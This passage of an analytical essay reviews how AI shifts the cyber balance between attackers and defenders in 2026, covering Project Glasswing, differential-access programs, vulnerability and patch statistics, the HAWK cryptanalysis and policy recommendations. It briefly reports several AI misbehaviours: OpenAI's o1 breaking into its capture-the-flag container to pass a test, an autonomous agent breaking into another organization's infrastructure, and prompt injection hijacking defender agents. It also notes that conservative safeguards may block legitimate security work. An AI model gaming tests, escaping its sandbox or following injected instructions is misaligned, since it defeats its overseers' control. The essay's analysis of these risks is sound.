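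The National Academies took a view closer to that of Potter and co-authors in 2026. They expect AI to favor attackers in the near term because it shortens key stages of an attack and lowers the skill required. They think it could shift the balance toward defenders in the longer term, provided that investment and coordination continue, but they don't give a date either. They also note that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber capabilities or track how they change, so people could easily disagree about whether the shift had already happened.

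A newer survey, conducted by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, between April 30 and July 15, 2026, had similar results. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 57% of the 42 experts who completed the cybersecurity questions expected the balance to shift in attackers' favor in the near term, and 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defense. These answers are compatible, since AI could help defenders a great deal and still help attackers more.

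That is 24 of 42 people, a modest majority in a small sample. The result is interesting mainly for its date. A year after the Berkeley survey, and just after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, many experts still expected the attackers' gains to come in the future, so "near term" now meant a later period than it had a year earlier.

### What has happened since

The experts' two-year period runs until mid-2027, so it is too early to check their forecast. The evidence shows attackers and defenders both using AI much more than in 2025, but it doesn't show which side is ahead.

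In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents throughout their operations, including to break in, move between machines and take data out. He also said that less skilled criminals had made money by developing and selling AI-generated ransomware. If this is right, attackers now use AI for steps where the 2025 review found mostly research. But the testimony summarizes other people's reports, and doesn't count the attacks or estimate the damage. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. His testimony shows that attackers use AI, but not how much less they would have done without it, which is the comparison the paper's marginal-risk standard requires.

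At least one intrusion has also occurred without a criminal ordering it. In an interview in IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, IST's Mariami Tkeshelashvili mentions an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which an autonomous agent broke into another organization's infrastructure. It happened just after IST's survey closed, so the answers don't reflect it. The incident is evidence of what agents can do outside a laboratory, but it provides little evidence about whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

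Defenders are finding far more bugs than they did in 2024. Meserole cites a single flaw found in SQLite that year, 15 zero-days found by a Berkeley team in spring 2025, and roughly 20 found by Google's Big Sleep agent by that summer. Mosk reports that in 2026 Anthropic said its Glasswing partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after one month. These counts don't measure quite the same thing, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain such a large increase. Most of the 10,000 were still undisclosed at the time, and many may have been waiting for a fix.

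The best evidence on whether this bug-finding stops attacks also comes from Mosk, though it needs careful reading. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws within a month. Afterwards, this share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%.

The number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to large non-Chinese firms, so most of the improvement could come from firms disclosing more flaws. For example, if a firm goes from disclosing 1,000 flaws to disclosing 2,500, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share exploited falls from 1.4% to 0.56%, a drop of 60%, even though no attacks were prevented.

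The result is still good news for defenders. The surge in disclosures didn't cause a surge in attacks within the one to three months that Mosk could observe, even though every published flaw gives attackers a hint. But these were some of the best-resourced companies in the world, and they had a model that most attackers couldn't get. The study therefore tests what happens while defenders are ahead in AI, which is the situation priority access is meant to create, but not what happens once attackers catch up.

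Patching has changed less. Mosk cites research that found that after someone detects an attack on a zero-day, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, because some flaws stay open for a very long time. Fix times at the Glasswing firms held steady, though Potter and co-authors had hoped they would get shorter. Mosk also couldn't see whether or when customers installed the patches. That determines whether the attackers' advantage ever ends in the toy calculation above, and there is still very little data on it.

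Forecasts about what AI can do have become outdated sooner than forecasts about who benefits. In April 2025, Potter and co-authors wrote that AI could not carry out attacks on cryptography. Fifteen months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

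The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

This discovery was a defensive success that took little effort to act on, because nobody had deployed HAWK yet and there were no customers to notify or devices to update. If HAWK had already been protecting software updates on millions of machines, everyone using it would have had to replace it before attackers could exploit the same discovery.

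## What the authors recommend to developers, defenders and policymakers

Potter and co-authors mainly advise AI developers and the security community. Broadly, they ask developers to make their models harder to misuse and easier for defenders to access, and they ask researchers and security teams to automate more of finding and fixing flaws. They propose no laws, and their policy advice is brief.

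### AI developers

In 2025, developers' pre-release security tests consisted mainly of capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A good score shows that a model has some hacking skill, but is weak evidence of whether it could carry out a whole attack. Potter and co-authors recommend that developers test more broadly, work with ethical hackers on realistic scenarios, and publish detailed reports of the results.

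Developers have taken up part of this. OpenAI gave its security model GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the US and the UK, who could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges also resemble a real intrusion much more closely than a puzzle does. But Mosk notes that the institute's test networks had no active defenders trying to stop an attack.

The second recommendation is to use several layers of protection, because attackers can get around any one of them. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit the actions the surrounding system allows. If three layers each stop 80% of misuse attempts (an invented figure) and fail independently, only 0.8% of attempts get through, but if the same attempts get past every layer, 20% do.

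In its May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Strict safeguards also hinder defenders because of the equivalence-class problem. A filter that stops criminals from writing exploits also stops a defender who needs an exploit to test a fix. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, a company manager said that its safeguards were deliberately conservative and might block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

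The Chinese AI company Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that it released in October 2026 and whose weights anyone can now download. Users of a downloadable model can't simply undo this, as they could switch off a filter, but it probably leaves much of the hacking skill in place. Mosk notes that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which developers want their models to have.

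### Who counts as a defender

Potter and co-authors also recommend differential access, which means giving trusted defenders a capable model earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. If the same tool helps both attackers and defenders, controlling who has it is one of the few ways to help only the defenders. The authors admit it is hard to say who the "established defenders" are. A bank's security team obviously qualifies, but an independent bug hunter or a company that does security work for an intelligence agency is harder to judge.

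Anthropic chose the first participants itself. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program started in April with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, covering industries such as power, water and healthcare.

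OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, relied more on checking applicants' identities and monitoring what they did. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI still prohibits participants from stealing data, creating malware and running unauthorized tests. It also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

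In October 2026 Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by opening three levels of access to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes what each level allows and what applicants have to show. (A "red team" attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses.)

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | Proof of identity and a description of the security work |
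| Red Team Access | Authorized attack tests and exploit development | Organizations | Depends on the applicant: for example, a testing accreditation, certified staff or past test reports |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Permission to test such systems, and a detailed review that involves the US government |

This is a workable answer to the authors' question, but it mostly shows who the applicants are and what work they do, and can't show what they will do with the model. Anthropic therefore keeps members' usage data so it can look for misuse, and requires protections against stolen accounts. It also considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

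According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI doesn't think it is practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and prefers to rely on verification and accountability. This differs less from Anthropic's current program than it sounds, because someone at OpenAI still has to decide what counts as enough verification.

### Small defenders

One objection to differential access is that it helps the organizations that were already best protected. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which a large bank can do much more easily than a rural clinic. By June, a little over 200 companies and governments had access. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools. If the true number is 200,000, about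 one in a thousand had access.

Individual researchers and volunteer maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's free security scanning has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects.

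A small organization can also benefit from the model without using it. If Microsoft uses the model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a clinic gets the fix with its next update. Small organizations may also benefit indirectly from the outside researchers who turned to other companies' software after Glasswing launched. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported about two and a half times as many flaws elsewhere, in code the restricted model hadn't reached.

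These replies are fairly convincing for a clinic that runs ordinary commercial software and installs updates. They are less convincing for one that depends on old or custom software, because no vendor is searching that code for vulnerabilities. Credits don't help much if nobody on staff has time to use them.

Anthropic's terms exclude firms in China and Russia altogether because of the risk that a hostile government gets the model. That risk may well justify the restriction, but the excluded firms include Huawei and Lenovo, which sell products around the world. The restriction can therefore also leave customers in other countries with less secure software, even if they have nothing to do with either government.

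### How long a head start lasts

Differential access gives defenders a head start, but that head start can end when attackers get a comparable open-weight model, which they can download, run without supervision and modify to remove its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated that such models trail the best ones in cybersecurity by 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). That estimate roughly fits Anthropic's expectation, published in June, that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

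Whether a head start of six or seven months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find. Suppose they have 200 days and find flaws at a steady pace. (This calculation isn't from the sources.) If each flaw takes 14 days from discovery to an installed fix, defenders finish 93% of the fixes before the head start ends. If it takes 100 days, they finish half. At the 471 days cited for hospitals, they finish none, and even a flaw found on the first day stays open until 271 days after attackers catch up.

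The 14-day figure is Anthropic's estimate of the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. It understates the delay because it leaves out the time customers take to install the patch, and it may also leave out flaws that nobody had patched yet. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Anthropic says it probably missed some patches, and the share has probably risen since, because many of the reports were recent. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

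A head start of six or seven months therefore looks long enough for a large software company to fix much of its own code, but too short for the slowest users to install the fixes. It can also be shorter in practice, because an attacker who steals a verified user's account or tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model. But defenders with early access to each new model get a new head start on the flaws that older models couldn't find.

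### Researchers and security teams

Potter and co-authors first recommend that researchers build better benchmarks, with tests that cover each step of an attack, run on realistic systems and change as attacks change. They also recommend checking the tests carefully, because an agent can succeed by exploiting a mistake in the test. OpenAI's o1 model did this when it broke into the software container that hosted a capture-the-flag challenge.

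The authors also recommend that benchmarks measure how much AI helps human attackers, which is closer to marginal risk than a score for AI working alone. In a made-up example, beginners break into 5% of test systems on their own, an AI agent breaks into 10%, and beginners using the agent break into 30%. Testing only the agent would miss most of the danger. The authors recommend including existing non-AI tools in the comparison, since attackers already have those.

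Potter and co-authors' main advice to security teams is to combine AI with program analysis, which is conventional software that examines other software for errors. These tools are exact, but a large program can have too many paths for them to examine. AI can suggest which paths to examine, and the tools can then check whether the possible errors it flags are real.

Potter and co-authors cite DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), where systems found and patched zero-days in real software, as evidence that AI can help with both tasks outside the laboratory. The competition doesn't show that AI can help deploy patches.

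A 2026 flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library used by billions of devices, shows where their other recommendations would apply. Mythos Preview found the flaw, which would have let an attacker forge the digital certificates that browsers and other programs use to check that a website is genuine. A fake bank website could then have looked real to the user. The library's developers have since patched the flaw.

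| Stage | What has to happen | What the authors recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers avoid creating the flaw | Formal verification, secure code generation and memory-safe languages |
| Discovery | Someone finds it before an attacker does | AI combined with program analysis |
| Triage | Experts confirm that it is real and find its cause | Groups of AI agents that trace the cause with analysis tools |
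| Patch | Developers write a fix that works and breaks nothing else | AI-written patches, with automated testing and, where possible, proofs |
| Deployment | Device makers and users install the fix | AI that writes tests, resolves software conflicts and corrects configurations |

The first stage could save the most work, because preventing a flaw removes the need to patch it. Memory-safe languages might not have prevented the flaw in this library, since a program can handle memory correctly and still accept a forged certificate. Formal verification could have, if someone had thought to prove that the library rejects forged certificates.

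Triage took much more human effort than discovery. Anthropic says that it or an outside security firm usually reproduces the flaw, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. These checks are necessary because, of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious, reviewers confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

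To check an AI-written patch, Potter and co-authors recommend differential fuzzing, which feeds the same unusual inputs to two versions of a program and compares the results. The patched version should reject forged certificates and treat valid ones exactly as before. This is good advice because many AI-written patches stop one crash without properly fixing the flaw. Fuzzing can't cover every input, so the authors would also like proofs.

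Deployment is probably the hardest stage for wolfSSL, because the library is built into other companies' products. Each manufacturer has to put the new version into an update, test it and get customers to install it. AI could speed up the testing, but it can't make manufacturers support devices they stopped selling years ago.

Flaws are much easier to fix when a company controls the code. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its scanning and patching tool, used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. This supports the authors' advice to automate patching and suggests that open-source projects need more people as well as better tools.

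Defenders who use AI agents also have to secure them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it may follow them. Potter and co-authors recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, isolating them from other systems and monitoring them in real time. For example, an attacker who takes control of an agent that sorts security alerts can't use it to change passwords if the agent lacks that permission. The authors would eventually like proofs that whole systems of this kind are secure, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to produce them yet.

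### Ordinary users

Attacks on people were the best-documented harm in the 2025 review, yet the recommendations for preventing them are among the least developed. Potter and co-authors recommend teaching people about AI-enabled scams, with training adapted to what each person already knows. They also suggest showing warnings only when a message looks like fraud, because people learn to ignore constant warnings. They concede that education isn't enough, and it may become less effective as scams lose the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that people used to look for.

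Other measures don't depend on the victim noticing anything. Online platforms can look for accounts whose behavior and writing style suggest a malicious bot. Defenders can also run decoys that waste attackers' time, as one company did with a chatbot that spoke to phone scammers in a grandmother's voice. Such decoys are less useful against scammers who use AI to make the calls, because those scammers spend much less of their own time on each one.

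A case from Project Glasswing suggests that checks at the point of payment may be more useful. Someone broke into a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up a $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer, even though the attacker had already taken over the customer's email. This is a single example, and it comes from the company that sells the model.

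### Policymakers

Potter and co-authors' main idea for policy is graded transparency, in which AI developers would share different amounts of information with the public, trusted third parties and governments. Publishing a full account of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers, while secrecy leaves policymakers uninformed, and graded transparency is meant to solve both problems. The authors want policymakers to know more about how companies develop AI, but they say that graded transparency would be hard to put into practice and don't specify who should see what.

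Some practices in 2026 resemble this recommendation. OpenAI gave government testers access to its security model. For unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing useful to attackers, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match it. Both companies did this voluntarily, though, and could stop.

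Governments have also begun using these models and helping decide who else gets access, roles the authors barely discuss. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that OpenAI plans to offer its cyber program to federal, state and local agencies, including those that run public health systems and local infrastructure. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large security projects like Glasswing, which would also partly address the worry about two companies choosing who gets protected.

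Potter and co-authors acknowledge the argument that open-weight models encourage innovation, but ask for a careful risk assessment before a developer releases a model's weights. A developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a release is hard to reverse.

Under their standard of marginal risk, the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of hacking skill adds a lot of risk, while a second model of the same quality adds much less because attackers can already use the first. The benefits of openness don't shrink in the same way for small defenders who can't get verified or afford the commercial models. A good assessment would therefore compare a new model with the best one attackers can already download, and that comparison can change within months.
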